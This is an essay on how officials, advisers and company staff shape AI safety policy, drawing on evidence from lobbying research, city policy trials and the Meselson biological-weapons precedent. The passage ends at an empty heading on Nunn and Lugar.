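# How insiders in governments and companies shape AI safety policy, and how to equip them

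## Who the insiders are and where AI safety decisions are made

AI safety policy consists of the rules and commitments meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Governments write some of it, and the companies that build the systems write much of the rest. Researchers, campaigners and journalists debate it in public, but the wording tends to come from a much smaller group of officials, ministers' advisers, legislative staff and company employees, and the few outsiders they consult. Their contributions are often hard to trace, even when the resulting policy is public.

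A small example is the form on which companies report how they manage the risks of their AI systems under the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments began in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, launched a new version of the form on 28 May 2026. In the first version, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the opening question was how a company defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The second version, the *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0*, adds a question, 1A, on how the company defines the thresholds at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, count as "unreasonable". A company with no formal thresholds may describe its decision criteria instead. The change is only a sentence or two long, but a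 company that answers has to put in writing how it decides that a risk is unreasonable, or that it has no way of deciding.

Several groups could have changed that sentence. A working group of G7 officials oversaw the draft of the first version with support from the OECD, and experts from business, academia, civil society and research institutes commented on it, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Twenty organisations in ten countries then tested the form over the summer of 2024. The OECD's *G7 reporting framework* page adds that "leading AI developers" informed the work. For the second version, the OECD (2026) credits a pilot with organisations from seven countries and "input from individual experts", whom it does not name. A fairly wide range of people could therefore have proposed question 1A, and a handful of officials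 could probably have removed it. The form has no separate question on whistleblowers, either because the idea won too little support or because nobody pressed for it. It only mentions "confidential channels to report concerns" among examples of staff training.

However, reporting is voluntary, and the first round produced only 25 reports (OECD, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*). By the end of May 2026, more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form. They included OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and a preparatory school, but not Anthropic, Google or Meta. Brookings (2026) found that the flexibility of the first-round form attracted varied participants but made their reports hard to compare and left the form's purpose and audience uncertain. Answers to Question 1A will probably be hard to compare too, because they are free text.

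### What counts as AI safety policy

The term covers four kinds of instrument: laws, executive orders, voluntary agreements and the safety frameworks that companies write for themselves.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is a convenient summary of the laws for company staff. California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold of 10^25 operations.

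Executive orders are faster and usually less demanding. In June 2026, President Trump asked companies, by executive order, to give the US government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Voluntary agreements often accompany such orders. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported an order and an accord together on 29 September 2026.

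A safety framework is a company's published rules for testing its models and for what it will do when they become dangerous. These frameworks began as voluntary documents, but California's SB 53 now requires every large developer to publish one and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. An employee who drafts part of a framework is therefore writing rules that the state can enforce, which also gives the company a reason to keep them vague. In the EU, signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that declines, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act.

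Advocates of such rules mostly have catastrophic risks in mind. SB 53 and the EU code both list help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape the control of the people who develop or use them. The EU code adds harmful manipulation, and SB 53 adds serious crimes, such as murder or extortion, that an AI system commits on its own.

### Insiders, outsiders and the people in between

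An *insider* is someone whose job gives them a part in an institution's decisions or regular access to the people who make them. An *outsider* tries to change an institution's decisions without a post in it or regular access to its decision-makers. Both terms are relative to an institution, so a safety researcher at OpenAI is an insider there but usually an outsider to the European Commission.

An *ally* is an insider who shares at least one specific aim and is willing to act on it. For example, a G7 official who thought companies should disclose their thresholds, and said so in the working group, would be an ally of anyone else who wanted the Hiroshima form to include a question about them. The official becomes a *champion* by putting their own time, reputation or political capital into that aim, for instance by holding up a draft that other delegations want to finish. A *broker* is a person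 trusted by two groups that do not otherwise talk to each other, such as company engineers and diplomats.

A *trusted channel* is a working relationship through which a decision-maker accepts information without needing to check the sender's motives. It doesn't come with a job title, and wrong information passes through it as easily as right information.

Three cases put some strain on these definitions.

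- **A think-tank adviser who sees a minister every week** has no post in the ministry but does have standing access, which is enough to make the adviser an insider there. It says little about trust. The minister may value the conversation and still have officials check every figure. The adviser's position also depends on one person, and can end on the day the minister changes jobs.
- **A seconded academic** holds a temporary post in one institution while another employs or pays them; the arrangement is called a *secondment*. During the posting the academic is plainly an insider in the ministry. What makes the case awkward is the second loyalty, since the university, or whoever funds the post, may have interests in the ministry's decisions. After returning, the academic is an outsider again, perhaps with a trusted channel left over.
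- **A chief executive who lobbies for regulation** is the most powerful insider in the company. Towards a legislature the same person is an outsider, unless officials keep a line open to them. The executive can still be an ally in a company on a specific aim, say mandatory testing, because the definition requires a shared aim and not a pure motive. A trusted channel to government is another matter. A testing rule might cost smaller rivals more than it costs the executive's own company, and an official who did not check for that would be careless.

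### Four distinctions that people run together

Discussions of "insider work" often confuse four distinctions. The first is between *inside advocacy*, which means arguing for a policy from within an institution or through people within it, and *outside pressure*, which means press coverage, campaigns, public letters, lawsuits and votes aimed at the institution. The second is between work done in private and work the public can see. The third is between work addressed to the executive branch and work addressed to the legislature. The fourth is between operational work, such as drafting a clause or arranging a meeting, and intellectual work, which means producing research and arguments.

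People confuse them because they often occur together, but each can occur without the others. Curi (2026) interviewed Scott Kupor, who runs the US government's personnel office and co-chairs the White House task force on AI, for *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*. Kupor, an insider, argued publicly that rigid legislation could be obsolete almost at once. Many of the experts who sent the OECD suggestions for its form were outsiders working in private.

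| Work | Position | Visibility | Branch | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kupor's interview with Curi | Inside | Public | Executive | Intellectual |
| Experts' suggestions for the Hiroshima form | Mostly outside | Private | Executive | Operational |
| The legal guide by Kodama and Chen | Outside | Public | Neither: it is for company staff | Operational |
| The review of the form by Brookings | Outside | Public | Executive | Intellectual |
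| A committee aide's draft amendment | Inside | Private | Legislative | Operational |

The confusion can lead people to misread evidence. Suppose a campaign briefs a hundred members of a parliament and thirty sign a statement. That is evidence about how legislators respond to requests for public commitments, but it is weak evidence about whether a private memo would influence a president's adviser, who has few peers, cannot easily sign anything, and may not take a second meeting if the first goes badly.

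### Where governments decide

Four parts of a government matter most. The office of the head of government settles disputes between ministries and decides which issues get immediate attention. Ministries hold most of the legal powers and do most of the drafting. Government testing institutes examine AI models for dangerous abilities. They supply evidence and technical judgement but seldom have the power to block a release. Legislatures pass statutes and budgets and, in some countries, confirm appointments. Their staff often draft the legislation and decide which experts the members hear.

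An advocate who relies only on the formal organization chart can miss influential officials. In June 2026, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* placed the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at the top of its list of officials running US AI policy. His place on the list fits his formal role, since Commerce had just imposed export controls on Anthropic and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US testing body. But the list also included the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who had no oversight of AI testing. Amazon's concerns about safety at Anthropic still went to him, and one unnamed source attributed his standing to the private sector's trust in him.

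The map also goes out of date quickly. In early October the president put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of the new AI task force, which was to report to the president and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force had 120 days. About a month in, Stephen Miller replaced Wiles, according to *Trump replaces chief of staff Susie Wiles with Stephen Miller* (Pantazi, Caputo and Walker, 2026). The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* described Wiles as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler" of the preceding eight months. Two weeks later the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was out, reportedly at Miller's urging. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) noted that a successor would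 need confirmation by a Senate that Democrats control from January. Disputes among these officials ran through most of 2026.

Upheavals like this open and close *policy windows*, short periods in which an event or a change of personnel makes a decision possible. A window probably closed on 6 November for anyone whose access depended on Wiles, while one may have opened for anyone who already knew Kirsten Davies, the acting cyber director. Neither could have arranged the timing, which is a reason to write memos and build relationships beforehand.

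Countries differ in where the weight falls:

- **United States:** The president's staff and a few department heads can act within days, by order or export control. Congress is slow, and states such as California and New York have legislated in the meantime.
- **United Kingdom:** Ministers sit in Parliament, so a backbencher who takes a briefing this year may run a department later. The testing body, the AI Security Institute, is part of the science and technology ministry.
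- **France with the EU:** The binding law is European, and the Commission's AI Office applies it. In Paris the president's advisers and the ministers' personal staffs, known as *cabinets*, have more say over the French position than the National Assembly does.
- **China:** The Communist Party leadership sets the direction, and ministries and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, turn it into rules. The legislature rarely takes the lead, so outside expertise enters mostly through the universities, institutes and companies that ministries consult.

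### Where a frontier AI company decides

A frontier AI company is one that trains the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The second version of the Hiroshima form contains a good set of questions for mapping how such a company makes decisions. They cover who has authority to deploy a model, what evidence and sign-offs the company requires, and which bodies have "advisory versus decision-making authority" over risk. An outsider looking for an ally most needs to know which bodies advise and which decide, because job titles do not show this.

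Following a single model from training to release gives a rough picture of who makes the decisions, though companies vary and the real division of power is seldom public. Research leads decide what to train and how much computing power to use, often long before anyone else has a model to examine. The safety team tests the result and writes up the risks. In most companies its conclusion is probably a recommendation, and its influence depends on how much time and access the team had. The EU code tries to protect this work by requiring signatories to keep risk staff independent and recommending that evaluators get at least twenty business days before a release.

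Lawyers have more influence over safety than their titles suggest. When something goes wrong, someone has to judge whether it meets the legal definition of an incident. If it does, California law gives the developer 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; under the EU code, the limit is two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Lawyers also tend to have a say in how specific the safety framework is. The policy team handles what the company asks of governments. Its members are often the only employees officials and campaigners meet, so it is easy to overestimate their influence over a release.

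When the research leads and the safety team disagree, the chief executive normally decides. Other employees sometimes influence the decision, for example through collective letters.

In most companies, the board can dismiss the chief executive. Curi reports that Kupor and others in the US administration believe outside audits and direct reporting to boards carry securities-law consequences serious enough to rival traditional government oversight. Those consequences may motivate directors, since few want to face a lawsuit. But directors typically meet a few times a year and learn about the models largely from the executives they oversee, so oversight through the board depends on auditors or safety staff being able to reach directors without going through the chief executive.

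## Deciding when to work through insiders and when to press from outside

A safety researcher who can reach a company director, or a campaigner who knows a minister's adviser, has to decide whether to use that access or press from outside. Using the access is often faster, but the result then depends on a few people who may leave, and the request is limited to what those people could agree to.

### Why a trusted channel can be faster

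Suppose a ministry is drafting guidance on how AI companies should report safety incidents, and a researcher emails the official in charge to say that the draft's 30-day deadline is far too long. An official who has never heard of the researcher has to find out who pays them, whether their figures are right and which companies would gain from a shorter deadline. This could take a week, so a busy official is more likely to leave the email unanswered. If the objection comes through a channel the official trusts, the official can skip most of these checks and go straight to the argument.

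Through the channel, the researcher also learns things that consultation notices leave out. The text is often settled when the ministry sends it to other departments, which happens before the official closing date. A suggestion that arrives before then requires only a small edit from the official, whereas a later one can reopen a compromise between several departments. Someone who knows the procedure can also tell the researcher who has to sign off on the change and whether the lawyers have to see it.

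The official who writes "72 hours" into a draft makes it the default. Anyone who prefers 30 days has to notice the number, object to it and give a reason, and few readers of a forty-page draft object to more than a handful of points. Outsiders can propose wording too, but an insider has to add it to the draft.

Privacy helps most when the decision-maker has already taken a position. A minister who has told reporters that a 30-day deadline is enough will find it hard to accept a campaign's demand for a 72-hour deadline, because that would look like a defeat. In a private conversation, the minister can ask a basic question, concede the point and later announce the new deadline as the ministry's own idea.

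Guidance also requires convincing fewer people than a statute does. It may need two or three signatures, while a statute needs a majority, often in two chambers. Each signatory can usually block the guidance, which reduces the advantage, but the researcher can spend far more time on each person.

An insider who opposes the change can use all of this equally well. An official who prefers 30 days also knows the closing date and can hold the researcher's note until after it has passed, and the researcher may never find out why the idea failed.

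Direct measurements of these effects in AI policy are lacking. The closest evidence comes from American lobbying and city government.

### What clients pay lobbyists for

US lobbying firms have to report what each client pays them and which lobbyists did the work. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) used these reports to estimate how much clients pay for access. It examined what happened to the revenue of lobbyists who were former congressional staff when the politician they had worked for left Congress. A senator's retirement doesn't change what a lobbyist knows about tax law or Senate procedure, so if the lobbyist's revenue falls, clients must have been paying partly for the connection to the senator.

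The data covered 1998 to 2008 in half-year periods. During that time, 88 lobbyists saw a senator they had worked for leave office, and 145 saw a House member they had worked for leave. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues compared them with lobbyists who had worked for politicians of the same party and chamber who stayed. When a senator left, revenue fell by 24% on average, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. Revenue showed no clear decline beforehand, dropped within the first half-year, and was still about 20% down three years later. The drop was larger if the senator had sat on a committee that controls money (36% for Finance and 31% for Appropriations). The average effect for House members was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although revenue fell by 35% when the departing member had sat on the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee.

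This kind of access seems to depend on particular people in powerful posts and to end when they leave. However, the lobbyists kept roughly three quarters of their revenue, presumably because they still had their expertise and other contacts. Revenue also measures only what clients will pay, and the study has no direct evidence that any client got a better law or got it sooner.

Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, compared the roles of connections and expertise in a larger set of records, covering about 37,000 lobbyists between 1999 and 2008. They counted lobbyists as connected to a politician if they had donated to the politician's campaign, and as specialists if at least a quarter of their work each year, by value, was on the same issue. When politicians changed committees, connected lobbyists tended to follow them to the new issues. The overlap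 in new issues was between 17% and 77% higher for connected pairs, depending on the statistical controls. If lobbyists mainly sold expertise, a health-care lobbyist would be expected to stay with health care when a friendly senator moved to defence.

Politicians also seem more willing to cross party lines for lobbyists who know the subject. They mostly keep to lobbyists of their own party, but about 26% of the specialists connected to a politician came from the other side, compared with 17% of the non-specialists. This is encouraging for technical experts who do not share a government's politics.

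Clients nevertheless paid more for connections. A lobbying report that listed someone with a relevant connection was worth about 8 to 10% more than a comparable report without one, while listing a relevant specialist added 3 to 5%. When Bertrand and colleagues estimated the value of individual lobbyists, the specialists' premium disappeared, while past experience in the White House added 12 to 15%. Even when Congress took up their issue, specialists did not earn more, and non-specialists began lobbying on it instead.

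This should probably sober an AI researcher who expects expertise to win influence on its own once politicians take an interest. But a price reflects scarcity as well as usefulness, and people who can explain what a model evaluation does and does not prove may be harder to find than specialists in farm subsidies were in 2005. Both studies also concern paid lobbying, mostly of Congress, so they provide little evidence about how a president's adviser treats an unpaid expert, and none about speed.

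### Why cities left tested reforms unused

Having both access and good evidence does not guarantee adoption. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which tests small changes to government letters and emails. A typical trial compared an ordinary letter about unpaid traffic fines with a simpler one.

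Most advocates work in less favorable conditions than these. City staff had helped to design each change and had dealt with legal and political objections before the trial began, and the Behavioural Insights Team presented the results to the departments afterwards. Even so, when the researchers contacted the departments from 2021 on, the cities had adopted only 27% of the changes. Of the 15 staff contacts who recalled the results, 14 recalled them correctly, so forgetting is not an obvious explanation.

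The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the changes that had produced statistically significant improvements and 25% of those that had done nothing or made things worse. Researchers and practitioners surveyed by DellaVigna and colleagues had expected cities to adopt 47% of the successful ones. Cities adopted 33% of changes when they still employed the staff member who had worked on the trial and 19% when they didn't, but with so few trials this difference could be chance.

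Whether the letter already existed did matter. Cities adopted 14 of the 21 changes to an existing communication (67%), but only 6 of the 52 that involved a new one (12%). DellaVigna and colleagues favour inertia as the explanation. An existing letter goes out every month anyway, so somebody only has to change the wording. A new letter goes out again only if someone decides to send it, and after most of the trials nobody did. When asked what would help, city officials ranked attention from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

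A letter about traffic fines is very different from a safety rule, and no industry lobbied against it. We also can't tell from the study whether insiders do better than outsiders, because every trial had insiders. Its main lesson for AI policy is that it matters whether a request changes something that already exists or requires something new. The question on risk thresholds in the Hiroshima form went into a document that the OECD was revising anyway, so it is closer to the 21 existing letters than to the 52 new ones. A proposal for a new inspectorate is more like the new letters, and a friendly official may not be enough to get it started.

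### Policy windows and expert networks

Two well-known theories in political science bear on the choice. One, John Kingdon's, concerns timing. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarizes it as three streams that run through a political system more or less independently: problems that people want solved, policies that experts have worked out, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and interest groups. A policy gets onto the agenda when the three come together in a short "policy window". "Policy entrepreneurs", who may be lobbyists working in public or analysts working out of sight, try to join the streams while the window is open.

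Kingdon's account explains more about how an issue gets attention than how it becomes law. Signé describes a later version, by Herweg and colleagues, that splits the process into an agenda window and a decision window. Vetoes and party numbers matter more in the decision window. Other work he reviews finds that participation narrows at this stage to people with formal authority. This suggests that outsiders can do a good deal to get an issue onto the agenda, but that most of them are no longer involved by the time a government is choosing between drafts.

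Policy windows also close. A summary of Kingdon in the Commons Library, a collection of material for campaigners, lists several causes, including a change of key personnel, the end of a crisis, and the lack of a single agreed alternative. Advocates can do something about the last by agreeing on one draft.

The other theory explains why officials listen to experts at all. Haas (1992) defined an *epistemic community* as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a practical policy aim. When officials face a problem they do not understand, such as damage to the ozone layer, they may not know what is in their country's interest. They turn to such a network, which then shapes both how they see the problem and what they do about it. If members take posts in ministries and international secretariats,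 their influence can last.

By this definition, AI experts as a whole are not an epistemic community. Many share an aim, but they disagree about how likely an AI system is to escape control and what would count as evidence that it might. Some smaller groups, such as people who evaluate models for help with biological weapons, come closer. Haas also set a limit on the theory. A case study in the same issue, on economists after the Second World War, indicated that experts could settle questions only in areas removed from political conflict. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that the idea had hardly developed since 1992, and that most research on it looked only at groups of scientists.

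### The case for pressing from outside

The most common objection to inside advocacy is that insiders depend on outside pressure for their access. An adviser may agree to a meeting on AI risk because a journalist embarrassed the minister the week before, and the expert who gets the meeting may wrongly credit their own tact. A poll can also help, since it lets an official assure a nervous minister that voters will not mind.

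Signé cites a study by Schiff (2024) which found that public attention to AI on social media preceded attention in Congress, but only when people discussed AI's economic effects, not its ethics. Outside pressure may therefore get legislators to act on AI without addressing the risk that campaigners had in mind, so someone still has to connect the attention to a particular clause of a bill.

A stronger argument is that legislatures and settled public opinion outlast any adviser, and a statute binds even officials who would never have agreed to it. California's SB 53 will still bind companies after everyone who worked on the bill has moved on. An executive order lasts only until a president withdraws it, and an informal understanding may not last that long.

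Another problem is that insiders stick to what is already acceptable to say. An adviser who talks about human extinction to a minister who thinks it is science fiction may not get another meeting. Advisers learn to make proposals that won't cause trouble. If they judge themselves by how many of their phrases appear in official documents, they will mostly see success, because acceptable phrases are the ones that get included. Outsiders can ask for a moratorium, which may make a licensing rule look moderate. Insiders can sometimes widen the range of acceptable proposals themselves, as Haas's experts did, but mainly when officials know they don't understand the issue.

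In *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, Anton Leicht argues that the successes of 2023 depended on shaping officials' first impressions of AI. In his account, politicians wanted someone to explain the technology, few people could, and those who could were able to explain the dangers in the same conversation. His main example is Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, who met prominent safety advocates repeatedly and whose government later set up the UK's testing institute and held the first AI Safety Summit.

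Leicht, writing after the Paris summit of early 2025, gives two reasons why this stopped working. The first is that politicians now know more about AI, and many think they know more than they do. The second is that the experts have reputations. An aide can quickly find out which side an expert took on SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and an expert who took a side no longer counts as neutral. Officials have therefore gone back to checking motives, and the channel has lost much of what made it fast.

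He also thought safety advocates had little else to rely on, because voters approved of safety rules in polls but did not rank them highly, neither US party had made them its own, and the rules were too costly to pass quietly with votes from both sides. Part of this is now out of date. Trump's order of June 2026 on testing models before release came from an administration whose vice-president had disowned AI safety in Paris. The claim about first impressions is harder to test, since we can't know what Sunak would have done in 2023 if different people had briefed him. He may already have been looking for an issue on which Britain could lead. If the claim is right, though, turnover has one benefit, because a new chief of staff or cyber director may have few fixed views on AI even if everyone around them does.

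Outside pressure also has risks. Leicht warns that alliances of convenience, for example with environmentalists against data centres, could leave safety advocates with the blame for whatever their partners get passed. Publicity can also kill a modest measure, such as a reporting requirement that both parties would have let through quietly, by turning it into a symbol they fight over. Campaigners who want a moratorium sometimes neglect requests that have a serious chance of succeeding this year, such as mandatory incident reporting.

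### A worked example

Some invented numbers help show how speed trades off against durability. A group with 1,200 staff hours wants a rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Two executive officials could issue the rule as an order if both agreed, or a 100-member legislature could pass it as a statute.

The group needs 100 hours for each official and has a 70% chance of persuading each one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both agree is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. In the legislature, 40 members would vote for the rule anyway, 30 are against it and 30 are undecided. Each undecided member takes 40 hours and has a 30% chance of agreeing, so the group has just enough time to brief all 30. It needs 11 of them for a majority. On average it will get nine, and its chance of getting 11 or more is 27% by the binomial formula.

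So far the officials look better, at a sixth of the hours, but only because the group has much better odds with each official than with each legislator. Having fewer people to persuade doesn't help by itself, because either official can stop the order. If the group had only a 30% chance with each official, as it does with each legislator, the chance that both agreed would be 9%. In the legislature, the group can lose 19 of the 30 undecided members and still win.

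To account for turnover, we can assume that the legislature votes within a year and does not repeal the statute, and that the order lasts only while both officials stay, because any successor drops it. If each official has a yearly chance *q* of leaving, the chance that the order is in force after *t* years is 0.49 × (1 − *q*)^(2*t*).

| Yearly turnover of each official | Order in force after one year | Order in force after three years | Statute in force |
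|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49% | 49% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 36% | 27% |
| 10% | 40% | 26% | 27% |
| 20% | 31% | 13% | 27% |
| 30% | 24% | 6% | 27% |

If the rule has to be in force after three years, the answer changes at a turnover of about 9.5%, where 0.49 × (1 − *q*)^6 equals 0.27. If it only has to be in force after one year, the answer changes at about 26%. Turnover above 10% is probably normal in senior political posts such as those Wiles and Cairncross held.

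The assumption that every successor drops the order is pessimistic. If half of them left it in place, the three-year break-even would double to about 19%. If the city letters are any guide, an order that changes a form or a routine is more likely to survive, because it continues when a successor does nothing.

The group could also split its time. After 200 hours with the officials, it would have enough time left to brief 25 of the undecided legislators. If the other five vote no, the chance of a majority falls from 27% to 10%. The split still gives the better chance of having some rule in force after three years, as long as turnover is below about 15%. Above that, the group does better to spend all its time on the legislators.

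Legislators do not decide independently. Party leaders move them in blocs, so the true chance could be much higher or lower than 27%, and a single well-placed party leader might matter more than all 30 briefings. Officials influence each other as well. A group using this arithmetic would do best to start with the turnover figure, because it can look up how long people have lasted in the two posts, while its estimate of whether they will agree is mostly a guess.

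### Matching the route to the request

Inside advocacy suits requests that a few officials can grant, that fit into something they are already writing, and that would be useful even if the change lasted only a year or two. Examples include adding a question to a reporting form or lengthening the testing period before a particular model release. A licensing system for the largest training runs is poorly suited to this approach because it needs a statute and a budget, companies would fight it for years, and no adviser could keep it quiet or see it through alone. Advocates would need support from legislators and probably voters, with insiders helping to get the details right.

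The choice also depends on whether the government is interested in AI safety. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at a British think tank on extreme risks, suggests three options for when ministers have lost interest: making the case for safety more widely, proposing measures that genuinely serve another of the government's goals, and preparing policies for when interest returns. Outsiders can make the wider case, but the other two options depend more on insiders, who know what the government wants this year and what a usable draft looks like. Preparing for a crisis is one of her examples of a shared goal, because a ministry that doesn't care about loss of control may still worry about cyberattacks on hospitals. She insists that the measures genuinely serve the other goal. There is a practical reason to agree with her, because an official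 who discovers that the stated purpose was a pretext will go back to checking everything.

A single organisation can work through insiders and press from outside at the same time, but doing both is awkward. A minister's adviser may stop sharing drafts with a group that publicly attacked the minister, even if the attack was fair. Separate organisations can divide the work, and an official who privately favours a rule may welcome a public campaign to cite in its support. The organisations should at least know what the others are asking for, or the insiders may settle for a weaker rule when public pressure could have won a stronger one.

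An advocate with good access also has a reason to use it early, since a sympathetic official may leave. It is usually worth asking that official for help with something that will outlast them, such as a clause in a bill, a line in a procurement contract or a change to a form that the next official will have to reissue anyway.

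## Three precedents from weapons policy

Researchers can follow some weapons decisions from start to finish, because governments have declassified the memos and phone notes and the participants have given their own accounts. Studies of lobbyists and city letters don't trace a single decision this way. In two of the cases below, the effort to influence policy succeeded. In the third, Niels Bohr reached both Roosevelt and Churchill but achieved nothing.

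### Meselson and the end of the American germ weapons programme

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. A treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, followed in 1972. According to Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018), Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, considered Meselson more responsible for the treaty than anyone else in the world. Meselson was a Harvard biologist with no government post in 1969.

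Meselson had already tried once and failed. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalls a summer job in 1963 at the new US arms control agency. An officer showed him round Fort Detrick, the army's germ warfare laboratory, and told him that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a good reason not to develop it. America could afford nuclear weapons and most countries couldn't, so America had no interest in pioneering a cheap substitute. The agency's director raised the question with McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, who had hired Meselson at Harvard and was on joking terms with him. Bundy replied that his people were busy and the agency should look into it itself. In 1967 Meselson co-wrote a letter asking President Johnson to review the policy, and 5,000 scientists signed it, but the programme continued.

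By then Meselson had another friend, Henry Kissinger, who worked next door at Harvard. They ate lunch in the same building and belonged to the same arms control seminar. While both were going through divorces, they sat in Kissinger's office and complained about how cold Harvard was. After Nixon chose Kissinger as his national security adviser, they ran into each other at Boston airport. As Meselson tells it, Kissinger asked what he should do about "your thing", and Meselson offered to write him some papers.

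The formal review began with the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, who asked Kissinger on 30 April 1969 for a study of chemical and biological weapons because he expected criticism of them to grow. The criticism arose largely because American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in the Vietnam War. Kissinger's staff agreed to the study within days, and on 28 May Kissinger ordered the departments to begin. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) summarises the declassified memos.

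Meselson now had a process to contribute to. In July he co-chaired a private meeting of 29 experts, including Michael Guhin, the official on Kissinger's staff who handled the drafts. Slater (1969), the head of one of the sponsoring institutes, reported the results to Kissinger in August, including a proposal that the United States ban its own biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The Meselson Archive's *1969*, an index of Meselson's letters, shows that Guhin also wrote to him on 30 July about a proposed paper on the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using gas and germs in war.

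Others gave the same advice. On 22 October Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, told Kissinger that the president's scientific committee had recommended ending the offensive programme and destroying the stocks. A summary in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* records that the American ambassador to the United Nations also pressed for a decision, warning that his delegation would be in difficulty without one. On 17 November, the day before the National Security Council met, a State Department official advised his secretary to support Laird's position that biological research should continue only for defence and to guard against technological surprise. By then State and Defense, the two departments most likely to disagree, agreed.

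The Pentagon's civilian head was willing to give up biological weapons after 25 years of development, even though they had not failed their tests. In *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, Jonathan Tucker describes a 1964 trial in which a cloud of bacteria stayed infectious for more than 60 miles over the Pacific. He considers Nixon's stated reasons, that germs were unpredictable and might cause global epidemics, demonstrably false. He thinks Nixon probably wanted to deflect criticism over Vietnam while keeping chemical weapons, which the Pentagon valued more. Meselson's explanation is that the armed services had little use for biological weapons. For most germs nobody knew the dose that would infect a person, so a commander could not work out how many aircraft to send. The United States also already had nuclear weapons. These accounts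 are compatible, and they make the renunciation look like a fairly small sacrifice for Nixon.

Meselson phoned Kissinger on the evening of the announcement and asked whether his paper had been useful. Kissinger said it had. He also said, according to a declassified note of the call, that they had done it "quietly which made it hard to mobilize objection". This is the best contemporary evidence for Meselson's influence, but it is not very strong, because Meselson had just praised the decision to the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and Kissinger had reason to be gracious. The newspapers also exaggerated their friendship. Meselson (1969) wrote to Kissinger the next day to apologise for the *Times*, which had called them close friends and neighbours, and said he didn't even know where in Cambridge Kissinger had lived.

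### Toxins and tear gas

The announcement did not settle what to do about toxins, which are poisons such as botulinum that living things produce but that chemists might one day make. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep them as chemical weapons, while the State Department wanted to give them up. In *What Policy for Toxins?*, an eight-page paper he sent Kissinger on 20 January 1970, Meselson argued that nerve gas was better than toxins for almost every military purpose, that a toxin programme would encourage poorer countries to start their own, and that keeping one would damage the president's credibility. For the last point, he borrowed a *Washington Post* editorial's line that the president could hardly have given up typhoid "only to embrace botulism".

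Guhin summarised the paper for Kissinger before a meeting with Meselson on 11 February, and his summary kept the line about botulism. A few days later Nixon renounced toxins too.

Statecraft's introduction says that Nixon did so "because of one man". In the interview, Meselson says that Kissinger had recommended a compromise, which would have banned toxins from living organisms but allowed synthetic ones, and that Nixon overruled Kissinger after reading Meselson's paper in Florida. Kissinger supposedly told Meselson afterwards that only the section on the president's credibility had mattered. Meselson was an old man recalling a conversation with a friend, and he got some details wrong, such as replacing typhoid with nerve gas when he quoted the editorial. In an earlier email to Kissinger's biographer, Meselson (2010) was more modest, describing himself as "on the periphery" of the reviews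 and writing that Kissinger himself had, "in the end", recommended renouncing toxins. He gave Kissinger much of the credit for making every department argue both sides of each option, which kept the choice open for Nixon.

Still, Meselson probably made the most difference on toxins. The departments disagreed and the stakes were low. Guhin had told Kissinger in December that the Joint Chiefs thought only one toxin, an incapacitating one, was worth further research. A good argument could plausibly sway the decision under those conditions, and Guhin's summary shows that Meselson's at least reached Kissinger's desk.

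Meselson used the same contacts to argue against tear gas and herbicides in war, but failed. American forces in Vietnam were using about 100 tons of tear gas a month, and Kissinger told him on the phone that the administration could not make a major decision until the war was over. In 1975, with the war ending, President Ford gave up the first use of both, with some exceptions. The comparison is useful because the main difference was that the army was using these weapons. Meselson had the same friend, and his papers were just as careful.

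### Nunn, Lugar and the Soviet arsenal

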